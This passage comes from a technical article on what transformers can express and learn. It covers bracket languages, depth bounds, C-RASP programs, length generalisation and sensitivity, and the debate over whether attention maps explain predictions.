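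where $n$ is the length of the string and $m_j$ is 1 if the bracket already has a partner and 0 if not. Any unmatched bracket outscores any matched one, and among unmatched brackets the nearest wins. The feed-forward part then compares each opening bracket with its neighbour on the right and each closing bracket with its neighbour on the left. If one opens and the other closes, it marks them as matched when they are of the same type and as an error when they are not.

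Layer 1 matches the two square pairs. The nearest bracket to the left of "are" belongs to "finds" and is also a closing bracket, so "are" stays unmatched in this layer. In layer 2, "keys" scores 1/6 and "finds" scores −1/6, so the head at "are" skips both completed pairs and reaches its subject. Layer 3 checks for errors and unmatched brackets and accepts the string if there are none. Each layer removes one level of nesting, so the number of layers depends on the string's depth but not on its length.

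A model that generates text has to predict "are" before seeing it. The second construction does this with two layers for any $D$.

1. A first-layer head takes the same running average of +1s and −1s that can check brackets of one type. At position $i$, this gives the depth $d$ divided by $i$. At "finds", the average is 1/5.
2. Layer normalisation removes the unwanted division by $i$. The feed-forward part encodes the depth as an angle, $\theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d}$. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by $i$ leaves the angle unchanged. With $D = 2$, depths of 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 18 and 45 degrees.
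3. A second-layer head looks for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is always the one that has to close next. Its score for position $j$ is

$$20D^2\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n}$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The first term rewards equal depth, the second rewards opening brackets, and the last breaks ties in favour of recent ones.

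At "finds", the scores are 82.2 for "keys", 80.8 for "finds" itself, 80.5 for "loses" and below 75 for the other two. The head therefore attends to "keys", from which the model determines that the next closing bracket must be plural.

With these scores, an ordinary softmax would give "keys" only 0.69 of the weight, so Yao and colleagues treat this head as a hard-attention head. They note that softmax can approximate hard attention if the model multiplies its scores by a large enough factor. In their example, that factor grows slightly faster than the length of the string.

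### Why the cap changes the result

Hahn's hard-attention theorem does not apply to the language when nesting depth is capped at $D$, because $D+1$ opening brackets in a row make a string invalid, whatever else it contains.

The two-layer construction instead avoids Hahn's soft-attention bound by using layer normalisation to enlarge small differences, but this stops working for long inputs if $\epsilon$ is positive. If a model with $D = 4$ normalises only the four numbers that encode depth, their variance at position $i$ is at least $9/i^2$. At position 20, this is over 2,000 times the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, but by position 1,000 the two are about equal, so the construction works for sentences but may not work for documents.

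Both constructions also need enough precision to tell positions apart. The number of bits must grow with $\log n$, and Yao and colleagues proved that slower growth is not enough for hard attention, even at depth 2. This requirement is small, since 20 bits can number a million positions. Their two-layer construction extends to unlimited depth if it also receives the string's length as input, though they doubted that training would find it.

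They did find that training works when nesting depth is capped. They trained two-layer transformers on 16 languages with up to 128 bracket types and up to 15 levels of nesting, then tested how often the models chose the correct closing bracket. Accuracy was above 99.9 percent on strings of familiar length and above 94 percent on longer ones. They studied one language more closely, with eight bracket types and ten levels, training on strings of up to 700 symbols and testing on strings of up to 1,400. Models that received each position $i$ as a single number proportional to $i$ stayed almost perfect on the longer strings. Models with sine and cosine encodings or learned position vectors did well only at familiar lengths.

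The single-number encoding worked better than learned vectors for brackets but slightly worse for English. Models trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text had a loss of 1.55 with the single number and 1.31 with learned vectors. The experiments show that attention can learn nesting of limited depth under suitable conditions, but those conditions were not the best for real text.

### A little more depth goes a long way

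Bracket strings with a capped nesting depth form a regular language, meaning that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise them. For two bracket types and four levels, the machine needs one state for each of the 31 possible lists of open brackets, plus one for rejected strings. Some other regular languages are harder for attention, such as one that requires tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this at every length.

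But the number of layers only has to grow slowly with the input length $n$. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to recognise every regular language. The proof treats each symbol as an instruction that changes the machine's state, and combines neighbouring instructions in pairs. In PARITY, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "keep". The four pairs in "10110100" combine into switch, keep, switch, keep. The second round gives switch, switch, and the third gives keep, so the number of 1s is even. Eight symbols take three rounds instead of eight steps, and doubling the length adds one round.

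In their most economical version, a string of length $n$ needs

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. Put the other way round, a transformer with a fixed depth $d$ can handle any regular language up to a length of order $2^{d/4}$. By this formula, 25 layers are enough for a 20-word sentence. The 32 layers of a small model such as OLMo 7B would cover 64 symbols, and the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B would cover 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal quote 107 and 440,000, which ignore the rounding in the formula.)

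These figures don't account for width. The feed-forward part combines two instructions by looking up the result in a table, and a complicated grammar has many possible instructions, so a network could have enough layers for an English sentence but be too narrow to hold the table. The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions.

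Experiments support the relation between depth and length. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on the five-object task and recorded the longest input at which each size reached 95 percent accuracy in its best run. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers. On the fitted line, 6 layers handle about 23 symbols and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven symbols. At least on this task, the depth needed in training was close to what the theory called for.

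### Every context-free language, at a price

A machine with a fixed number of states cannot track brackets nested to unlimited depth, so Dyck languages without a depth cap are not regular. The log-depth result therefore covers PARITY but not the brackets in Hahn's argument. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, extended the approach to every context-free language. Unlike the standard transformer, theirs repeats a block of layers a number of times proportional to $\log N$, where $N$ is the input length, and has extra blank symbols after the input, called padding, whose positions serve as storage.

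Their method splits a parse tree into pieces. In "The keys that the guard lost are missing", one piece is the claim that words 4 and 5, "the guard", form a noun phrase. Another piece, which has a gap, is the claim that words 1 to 8 form a sentence if words 3 to 6, "that the guard lost", form a relative clause. Every tree can be cut at some point so that no part is larger than about half of the whole. The method cuts there, then cuts each part in the same way, and reaches single words after a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$, even if the tree is very deep.

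The right place to cut is not known in advance, so the model tries every possibility in parallel. A piece with a gap has four boundaries, and specifying where to cut it takes two more positions. Each of the six can fall almost anywhere in the sentence, so the padding grows as $N^6$. Grammars with simpler structure need less padding.

| Type of language | Padding | Repeated layers | Padding for 20 words, ignoring constants |
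|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | $N^6$ | $\log N$ | 64,000,000 |
| At most one parse per string | $N^3$ | $\log^2 N$ | 8,000 |
| At most one parse, and at most one nested phrase per rule | $N^2$ | $\log N$ | 400 |

If English is context-free, it belongs in the top row, because many of its sentences have several parses. In "The owner saw the guard with the telescope", either person could have the telescope. The top row also assumes that some heads can read later words. If every head has a causal mask, as in a model that generates text, the figure given by Jerad and colleagues rises to $N^7$. These amounts are sufficient, but a better method might need less. Ordinary language models have neither this padding nor layers that repeat more often for longer inputs, so the theorem describes what attention could do in a different kind of model.

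The gains were modest in practice. Jerad and colleagues trained classifiers on several artificial languages with padding proportional to $N$, far less than the general theorem requires. The table shows the best accuracy from five runs.

| Language | Fixed depth | Repeated layers | Repeated layers and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$s followed by as many $b$s | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Brackets, one type | 85 | 86 | 86 |
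| Brackets, two types | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
| True logical formulas, operators between values | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| True logical formulas, operators after values | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest improvement, eight points, came on the one task for which their theory predicts that repeated layers without padding are enough. Earlier work had shown that fixed-depth transformers with enough precision can recognise brackets of two types, yet the best fixed-depth model reached only 83 percent on them. This gap comes from training rather than from a limit on what attention can express.

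### Heads that match grammatical links

Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training on ordinary text produces anything similar. Researchers began to study that question in real models soon after Google released BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Unlike a model that generates text, BERT can use the words on both sides. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 of its attention heads on parsed newspaper sentences. For each word, they found the other word to which a head gave the most weight and checked whether the parse linked the two. They compared the results with the best rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left.

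| Link | Best head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "keys") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb ("keys" to "lost") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition to its object ("to" to "cabinet") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to verb ("keys" to "are") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All links | 34.5 | 26.3 |

BERT was trained to predict missing words, not to parse sentences, so it is striking that one of its attention heads finds 87 percent of direct objects. For words other than nouns, where this relation does not arise, the head mostly attends to a separator token, much like the attention sinks in later models. The heads also do not always match linguists' conventions. In phrases with a possessive "'s", one head consistently links a different word from the one that the annotation marks.

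No single head parsed whole sentences, though. The bottom row gives the attachment score (UAS), the share of all links in the parse that a head recovers with the right direction. The best head beat a simple rule by only eight points. The link between subject and verb, on which agreement depends, was also among the weaker ones. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a probe to combine all the heads, with different weights for different pairs of words, and it reached a UAS of 77. The probe was trained on parsed sentences and also received information about the words themselves, so its score does not reflect attention alone. Still, it comfortably beat comparison systems, including one that used a mostly untrained BERT. The grammatical information is spread over many heads, each covering a few kinds of link. Only interventions can show whether BERT's predictions depend on these heads.

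### What hundreds of later studies report

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers available by mid-2025, with 3,074 results on syntax in transformer language models. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent recovered syntactic information. Of 140 mechanistic papers, which examine internal components such as heads and layers, 79 percent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The figure for mechanistic papers relies on each paper's own conclusions because their methods varied too much for a direct comparison.

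Behavioural tests show where that knowledge is stronger and weaker. The most widely used is BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs. One pair tests whether a model prefers "Many girls insulted themselves" to the same sentence with "herself". Guessing gives a score of 50 percent. The median score was above 85 percent in every category of agreement, but below 75 percent for binding (which noun a word like "herself" can refer to), quantifiers such as "every", and words like "ever" that normally need a negative. The three weaker areas all depend on meaning as well as form.

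The weakness in binding may be particular to BLiMP. Graichen and colleagues also analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from outside the benchmarks, covering 113 languages. Accuracy was again above average for agreement and below average for negation, but binding showed no clear weakness. Accuracy was also below average for hierarchical structure, the category closest to nesting. This result fits least well with the view that attention captures everyday grammar, although Graichen and colleagues suspected that the category mixed very different tasks. The good result for agreement rests largely on a single study, which supplied 77 percent of the scores in that category.

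The literature is also narrow. Sixty-nine percent of the papers tested only English, and 58 percent of the results came from BERT and its variants, so the medians mainly reflect English and older, mostly small models. Accuracy was about seven points lower for each step down a five-level scale of a language's digital resources. Larger models and those with more training data generally did better on BLiMP, and the best model matched or beat people in 7 of the 11 categories that the reviewers compared.

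The shares of 85 and 79 percent may be too high, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures. Graichen and colleagues still concluded that the models encode a good deal of syntax. But probes succeeded about equally often for every kind of grammar, including the kinds that models handle badly. Finding grammatical information inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it well. In addition, 81 percent of the work relied on observation alone.

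## The case that training, not architecture, sets the limit

According to the third view, many tasks that attention can express are not learnable, meaning that ordinary training does not find weights that perform them. If so, a proof that suitable weights exist is little help in predicting what a trained model will do. For example, Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that solve PARITY at every length, but the transformers they trained on the task did not learn such a solution. Recurrent networks learn PARITY easily and keep solving it on longer strings.

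### How many symbols can change the answer

The proof that one layer cannot compute PARITY at every length used average sensitivity. On a single string, sensitivity is the number of one-symbol changes that reverse the answer. For PARITY on "11010", it is 5, because changing any symbol reverses the answer. For majority, the task of telling whether a string has more 1s than 0s, the sensitivity on the same string is 3, because changing any of the three 1s reverses the answer and changing a 0 does not. On "11110", the sensitivity of majority is 0, because any single change leaves at least three 1s.

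Of the 32 strings of five symbols, 20 have two or three 1s. Majority has a sensitivity of 3 on each of those 20 and 0 on the other 12, so its average sensitivity is 60/32, or about 1.9. The table also includes FIRST, where the answer depends only on the first symbol.

| Task | Average sensitivity, 5 symbols | Average sensitivity, 101 symbols | Five-symbol strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
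| PARITY | 5 | 101 | 0 |
| Majority | 1.9 | 8.0 | 12 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agreement resembles FIRST here, since the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" depends on "keys" but not on "cabinet".

### Why sensitive tasks are hard to reach

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that lower the loss. A minimum of the loss is steep if a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that any transformer computing a highly sensitive function on long inputs must be at a very steep minimum.

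Their argument starts from Hahn's bound, by which one symbol among $n$ can move the final vector only by $O(1/n)$. In PARITY every symbol has to reverse the output, so something must enlarge these tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this when the entries of a vector are nearly equal. Let $B$ be the product of these enlargements over all layers. Hahn and Rofin proved that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

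where $C$ grows with the size of the weights and $H$ is the number of heads. For PARITY, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so longer strings need larger weights, more enlargement or both. For majority and FIRST, it stays bounded.

Very large magnification is fragile because it depends on entries cancelling almost exactly. With $\epsilon = 0$, layer normalisation magnifies the vector (0.0001, −0.0001) 10,000 times. If a small change to the weights turns it into (0.0101, −0.0101), the factor drops to about 99 and most of the sensitivity disappears.

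The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much a model's answers change when its weights shift slightly in a random direction. If the model answers +1 or −1, the mean squared change on long enough strings is at least the average sensitivity divided by $n$, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide models. For PARITY this bound is about 1, the same change as replacing every answer with 0, halfway between yes and no. Any shift, however small, causes this much change at some length, so weights learned from short strings would have to match the ideal solution exactly to keep working at every length. For majority, the average sensitivity divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero, so the theorem implies no such difficulty.

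Hahn and Rofin then trained ten models for each of several tasks at lengths from 4 to 30. For PARITY, the minima became steadily steeper as the strings got longer. For majority, FIRST and a task that outputs the average of the symbols, the minima were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little with length. They excluded runs that failed to fit their task, so every PARITY model they compared had learned PARITY at its own length. Models can therefore learn PARITY on short strings of one fixed length, but they have difficulty with long strings and with generalizing from short strings to longer ones.

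The same preference for less sensitive functions appears when the training data fit more than one function. Hahn and Rofin generated random yes-or-no functions of ten symbols and trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The models' answers on the remaining strings made the learned function less sensitive than the real one. This tendency should help with language wherever a choice depends on only a few words.

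### What random weights almost never compute

Average sensitivity makes FIRST look easy, but FIRST shares a property with PARITY, which is that no string has a sensitivity of 0. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that transformers with random weights almost surely lack this property on long inputs. They assumed $\epsilon = 0$ in layer normalisation. With probability 1, a transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of length $D$ then has at least

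$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of length $N$ on which no single change alters its answer, for every sufficiently large $N$. The weights that compute PARITY or FIRST at all lengths, by a fixed margin, therefore take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. Majority escapes the argument because the number of strings on which it is insensitive grows exponentially. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for majority do fill some volume.

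They extend the argument from random weights to trained ones by analogy with Bayesian inference, where a hypothesis that starts with probability zero can never gain any. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, so it could in principle reach weights that a random draw would miss. In their experiments, trained models kept the preference for low sensitivity and failed on PARITY, but learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths.

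The theorem applies only to sufficiently long strings, and it gives no minimum length. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, the formula gives about $N^{59}$ insensitive strings. For $N$ below about 535, this exceeds the total number of strings of length $N$, so the guarantee cannot hold for inputs that short and may need far longer ones. The proof also leaves out the $\log n$ scaling of attention scores that Chiang and Cholak's models used to generalise on FIRST. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a model will lose track of a subject in an ordinary sentence.

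### Programs that count

Sensitivity measures how many symbols matter, but not how hard they are to find. C-RASP, a small programming language, addresses the difficulty of finding them. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a number or a truth value at every position in a string. A line can check which symbol is at a position, count the positions up to and including the current one where another line is true, add, subtract or compare counts, and combine truth values. An extended version can also look back a fixed distance and use repeating position patterns, such as whether a position is odd or even.

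Attention is well suited to counting because a head can spread its weight evenly over the positions it has to count. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proves that programs in C-RASP, a language based on counting, recognise exactly the same formal languages as transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. A program that counts the results of other counts needs one transformer layer for each level of counting.

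Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a program for balanced brackets of one type, nested up to four deep. In words, its six lines are:

1. *Not too low*: so far, there are at least as many "(" as ")".
2. *Not too high*: so far, "(" leads ")" by at most 4.
3. *In range*: lines 1 and 2 are both true.
4. *Always in range*: line 3 has been true at every position so far.
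5. *Level*: so far, there are equally many "(" and ")".
6. *Accept*: lines 4 and 5 are both true at the end.

The program rejects "())(" because line 1 fails at the third position, which makes line 4 false from there on. Line 4 counts the positions where line 3 failed and checks that there are none. This makes two levels of counting, so the program needs two layers.

Counting can also handle several bracket types up to a fixed depth, because completed pairs cancel out. For example, "The keys that the guard loses and the owner finds are old" becomes "([][])", with round brackets for plurals. After "finds", one round bracket has opened at the outer level and none has closed, so the subject that still needs a verb is plural. At the inner level, two square brackets have opened and two have closed, so no subject there still needs a verb. The program never has to identify the most recent subject.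 This fits the good results that Yao, Peng and colleagues got on strings longer than those in training.

This cancellation works only if every verb is marked for number. "Lost" is not, so after many clauses with verbs like it, counts alone don't determine whether the pending subject is singular or plural. The program would have to find the latest subject, which C-RASP cannot express in general.

The simplest example is the task of saying which letter came last in a string of *a*s, *b*s and blanks. Counts always start at the beginning of the string, so no line can directly count only the *b*s since the last *a*. A recurrent network could solve the task by storing one letter and overwriting it whenever a new one arrives.

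Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved that a program with $k$ layers can recognise a string with exactly $k+2$ alternating runs of *a*s and *b*s, but not one with $k+3$. In their experiments, three-layer models scored 37 percent on six runs and four-layer models scored 100 percent. Deeper models fit the proof less closely, and ten-layer models scored only 62 percent on 12 runs, although ten layers should be enough.

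### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Length generalisation means performing a task on inputs longer than those seen in training. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves that, under an idealised form of training, transformers achieve this on every task that has a program in extended C-RASP. For each $n$, the training procedure takes transformers that can read $n$ symbols and keeps those that are correct on every string up to length $n/2$. It then picks one of the simplest, penalising layers, heads, numerical precision, large weights and attention to distant positions based on position alone. Once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every string up to length $n$. This works because the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and longer training strings eventually rule out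 the wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues did not prove the converse, that transformers fail on tasks without a program. The evidence for that comes from experiments, the largest set of which is by Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They worked out exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program. They also trained models on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. On languages with a program, models stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths, while on the others they typically failed soon after 50 symbols.

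The theory distinguishes languages that look almost the same. For example, there is a program for strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, but not for strings built from *ab* and *aabb*. However, the researchers tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language and kept only runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The results therefore measure how well successful runs generalise, not how often training succeeds.

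The guarantee also gives no practical estimate of how long the training strings must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs that need only two layers. If a transformer also rounds numbers inside attention, an algorithm can calculate a sufficient length, but that length grows exponentially with the size of the program.

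### First and last occurrence in pretrained models

Pretraining on vast amounts of text might remove these limits. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested this with retrieval and copying tasks. In the retrieval tasks, a model reads a string and a query symbol, and returns the symbol next to the query's first or last occurrence. For the string "r5k2r3k9" and the query "r", the symbol after the first occurrence is "5" and the symbol after the last is "3". Real prompts can pose the same problem. If a contract includes several amendments that each restate the notice period, the last one may be the one in force.

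Extended C-RASP has a program for the first occurrence. Each position counts earlier copies of its own symbol, and a count of zero marks a first occurrence. The program then copies whatever followed the marked "r", much as an induction head would. There is no program for the last occurrence, because it requires determining which of several competing values came last. There is a program for copying a string only if the string has no repeated symbols. The theory does not distinguish left from right or forward copying from backward copying.

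The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, using strings of 10 to 50 symbols. They also fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. In the longer retrieval strings, every copy of the query was in the first half, so the model had to look far back.

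| Task | Has a program | Prompted models, up to 50 symbols | Fine-tuned GPT-2, longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol after the only occurrence | Yes | Fairly good | Perfect |
| Symbol after the first of several occurrences | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Symbol after the last of several occurrences | No | Poor | Accuracy fell |
| Forward copying with repeated symbols | No | Nearly perfect | Accuracy fell |

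The prompted models' results did not match the theory. The models did badly on the first-occurrence task, although a program exists for it, and very well on copying repeated symbols, although none exists for that. But these strings were short, and the theory concerns strings longer than those in training. The fine-tuning experiments tested such strings, and their results matched the theory on every task.

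Pretraining also created a difference that the theory does not predict. All the prompted models were better at returning the symbol to the right of the query than the one to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. Veitsman and colleagues traced this to induction heads, which copy what came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads that copy what came before it were weaker in the pretrained models. Removing induction heads badly damaged forward copying but had little effect on backward copying, and removing the other kind did the reverse. Fine-tuning strengthened whichever heads the task required, and the difference largely disappeared.

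Copying longer text revealed a weakness that had not shown up in the short tests. The researchers asked the models to copy paragraphs of shuffled, repetitive mock Latin, each about 500 tokens long. Errors almost always began after a token that had appeared earlier with more than one continuation. With the same prompts, the models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, so meaning or more predictable wording may help them choose the right continuation.

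Pretraining therefore changed which operations the models could perform when prompted, but not which ones generalised to longer strings in the fine-tuning test. The fine-tuning test used only one model, which is small by current standards. Veitsman and colleagues also note that they did not know what lengths the pretraining data covered. If a large model has already been trained on a task at very long lengths, its failure to generalise further may rarely matter.

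### How far the theory reaches

The two theories idealise transformers in different ways. Layer normalisation is central to Hahn and Rofin's argument, but Huang and colleagues leave it out of their main model and multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. Hahn and Rofin's proof covers models without a causal mask, whereas models that generate text use one. It also describes the loss landscape rather than the path training takes through it. Huang and colleagues replace that path with a perfect search and a penalty that ordinary training lacks, though they argue that standard starting weights have a similar effect to the penalty. Their proof covers models with learned position vectors or none, so the evidence that it extends to rotary encoding comes mainly from experiments with small models.

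Training and architecture are also harder to separate than this view's name suggests. Recurrent networks learn PARITY with the same general training method, so gradient descent alone cannot be the obstacle. The steep minima come from the way attention averages and layer normalisation rescales, so the architecture still sets the limit by making some solutions hard for training to find.

Writing out intermediate steps changes what a model can learn as well as what it can express. If a model writes down the running parity after each symbol, each step depends only on the previous result and one new symbol, so sensitivity stays low. Hahn and Rofin found that the minima then stayed flat even for strings of about 300 symbols. But the guarantee of length generalisation covers only some of the tasks that such steps make expressible. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning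 With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the guarantee is limited to tasks in TC⁰, the class of fixed-depth threshold circuits. One obstacle is again the last-occurrence problem, because a model that has updated a value several times in its notes has to find the latest version.

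## The case that attention weights do not show what a model relies on

According to the fourth view, attention weights are weak evidence of how a model reaches its predictions, although they are easy to display and a map of them looks like a record of which words the model used. The scores that Clark and colleagues reported for BERT rely on these weights, since they depend on where each head puts its largest one. The dispute began in 2019 with networks simpler than transformers.

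### Swapping the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks on tasks such as telling whether a film review is positive. In most of them, an LSTM read the text in both directions and a single attention layer averaged the LSTM's states. They then kept each trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review containing the words "what a waste of time", the original weights were concentrated on "waste". A very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", gave the same output, a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words determine the answer. For patients with diabetes, changing the weights changed the output.

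The weights also agreed poorly with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to about 0.65 when the network encoded each word separately instead of using an LSTM. This suggests that the mismatch arises partly because an LSTM mixes information across words. Its state at "was" can already hold information about "waste", so weight on one word may bring in information about another. The same can happen in a transformer from the second layer on.

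Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had picked new attention weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They therefore trained a second network to match the outputs of the first while using different attention weights. On film reviews, the second network was as accurate as the first even when its attention weights were very different. However, when outputs were matched equally closely, its weights differed less from the original ones than Jain and Wallace's did.

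Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights were evidently larger for useful words. The alternative weights did as well as the originals on only one of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two news-sorting tasks, networks with equal weights did almost as well as those with learned weights, so swapping weights on those tasks could not reveal much.

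The case for interchangeable weights is weaker for question answering, which is closer to finding a relevant passage. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed that in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples, the alternative weights had moved to another occurrence of the correct word. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a second network in the same way failed to produce different weights for either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

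Both sides accept that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction, at least in classification. An attention map therefore can't be the only possible account of a prediction, though it may still be useful.

### Brackets and near-random attention

A stronger argument comes from a task simple enough that researchers can work out which attention patterns solve it. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies two-layer transformers that predict the next symbol in bracket strings with a capped nesting depth. Yao, Peng and colleagues had solved this task with a second-layer head that attends to the most recent unclosed opening bracket. An attention map of that head would show the algorithm directly. Wen and colleagues asked whether a model must use this attention pattern to solve the task.

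They assumed that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. They also set $\epsilon$ in layer normalisation to zero, so the second layer rescales the head's result to a fixed length and the softmax total no longer matters. For a matched pair, let $s_o$ and $s_c$ be the scores of the opening and closing brackets, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ their values after normalisation has subtracted the mean. Apart from minor conditions, a model that predicts as well as possible at every length must satisfy

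$$e^{s_o} v_o + e^{s_c} v_c = 0$$

The two brackets of a completed pair must cancel. Inserting more copies of the pair does not change the correct next symbol, but if each copy left a remainder, the remainders would add up until they swamped everything else. After rescaling, the result would no longer depend on which bracket was still open, and the model would get some long strings wrong.

This condition fixes how much one bracket of a pair outscores the other, and this lead must be the same at every position that attends to them. It doesn't fix how much weight the pair gets compared with the rest of the string. That weight can vary, for example, in "The keys that the guard loses and the owner finds are old", at the point where the model has processed "finds" and must predict a plural verb. Let $a$ stand for "a plural subject is waiting at the outer level" and $b$ for "a singular subject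 is waiting at the inner level".

| | Start token | keys | guard | loses | owner | finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | | ( | [ | ] | [ | ] |
| Value | 0 | $a$ | $b$ | $-b$ | $b$ | $-b$ |
| Equal weights | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Uneven weights | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The head outputs $0.17a$ with equal weights and $0.06a$ with the uneven ones. Layer normalisation turns both into the same vector, so the model predicts a plural verb either way. In the uneven case, 88 percent of the weight goes to words that don't affect the answer.

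Wen and colleagues proved that equal attention weights in both layers are enough for bracket strings of any length, without any position encoding. The first layer counts brackets to find the depth, and the second cancels the completed pairs. Their construction does much of the computation in an unusually deep feed-forward part, but models they trained with attention fixed to equal weights exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

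Ordinary training also produced varied attention maps. The researchers trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy. For one string, the researchers compared second-layer maps across 40 sets of random starting weights, keeping everything else the same. The average squared difference between two maps was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 between random maps. Most maps did not show the expected focus on the latest open bracket.

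The variation depended on how constrained the first layer was. Fixing its output to a simple code for type and depth reduced the average difference to 0.24. Other codes and learning rates still gave different maps, most of which lacked the expected pattern.

A clear attention map can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96 percent accuracy. Some of its heads showed a clear pattern of attending to closing brackets, which has nothing to do with copying the whole string. The model didn't need attention for this task, because the running vector at each position already contains the symbol to be copied.

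These results mean that we cannot infer a model's algorithm from one head's attention map alone. Larger models have even more possible solutions, although the theorems do not show which ones training on real text will favour. Wen and colleagues proved a similar result, that two large models with different behaviour can share any single weight matrix we choose to inspect.

They did not rule out analysing the model as a whole, and their condition helps with this because it combines scores with values. Among models with a fixed first layer, those that came closer to cancelling completed pairs were generally more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Training the models to ignore completed pairs added at the start of a string improved both the cancellation and the accuracy.

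### Large weights with little content

In models trained on real text, much of the weight has more mundane explanations, and attention sinks account for the largest share. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested what attracts the weight in the smallest GPT-2. The first token's share stayed at 0.56 when they erased its identity but kept its position, and fell to 0.02 when they kept the token but gave it the second position's vector. A map of this model's attention weights would therefore highlight the first word of almost any passage, whatever that word was.

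Oskin took the weight that heads in two layers of Mistral-7B gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the nearest 64 tokens. This did more damage than switching the heads off entirely. So a large weight on a sink can matter to the model's calculation even though the sink's content is irrelevant to the prediction.

Other heads follow position. When Oskin sorted the remaining weight of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads by the kind of token that received it, 214 heads gave their largest share to the previous token. At "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", a head that always attends one token back attends to "cabinet", which looks like a confusion of the two nouns. In "The keys are", the same head attends to "keys" and appears to identify the subject. Most heads were less consistent than this. The median head gave only 23 percent of its non-sink weight to its most common kind of target, so a label such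 as "previous-token head" describes only part of what most heads do.

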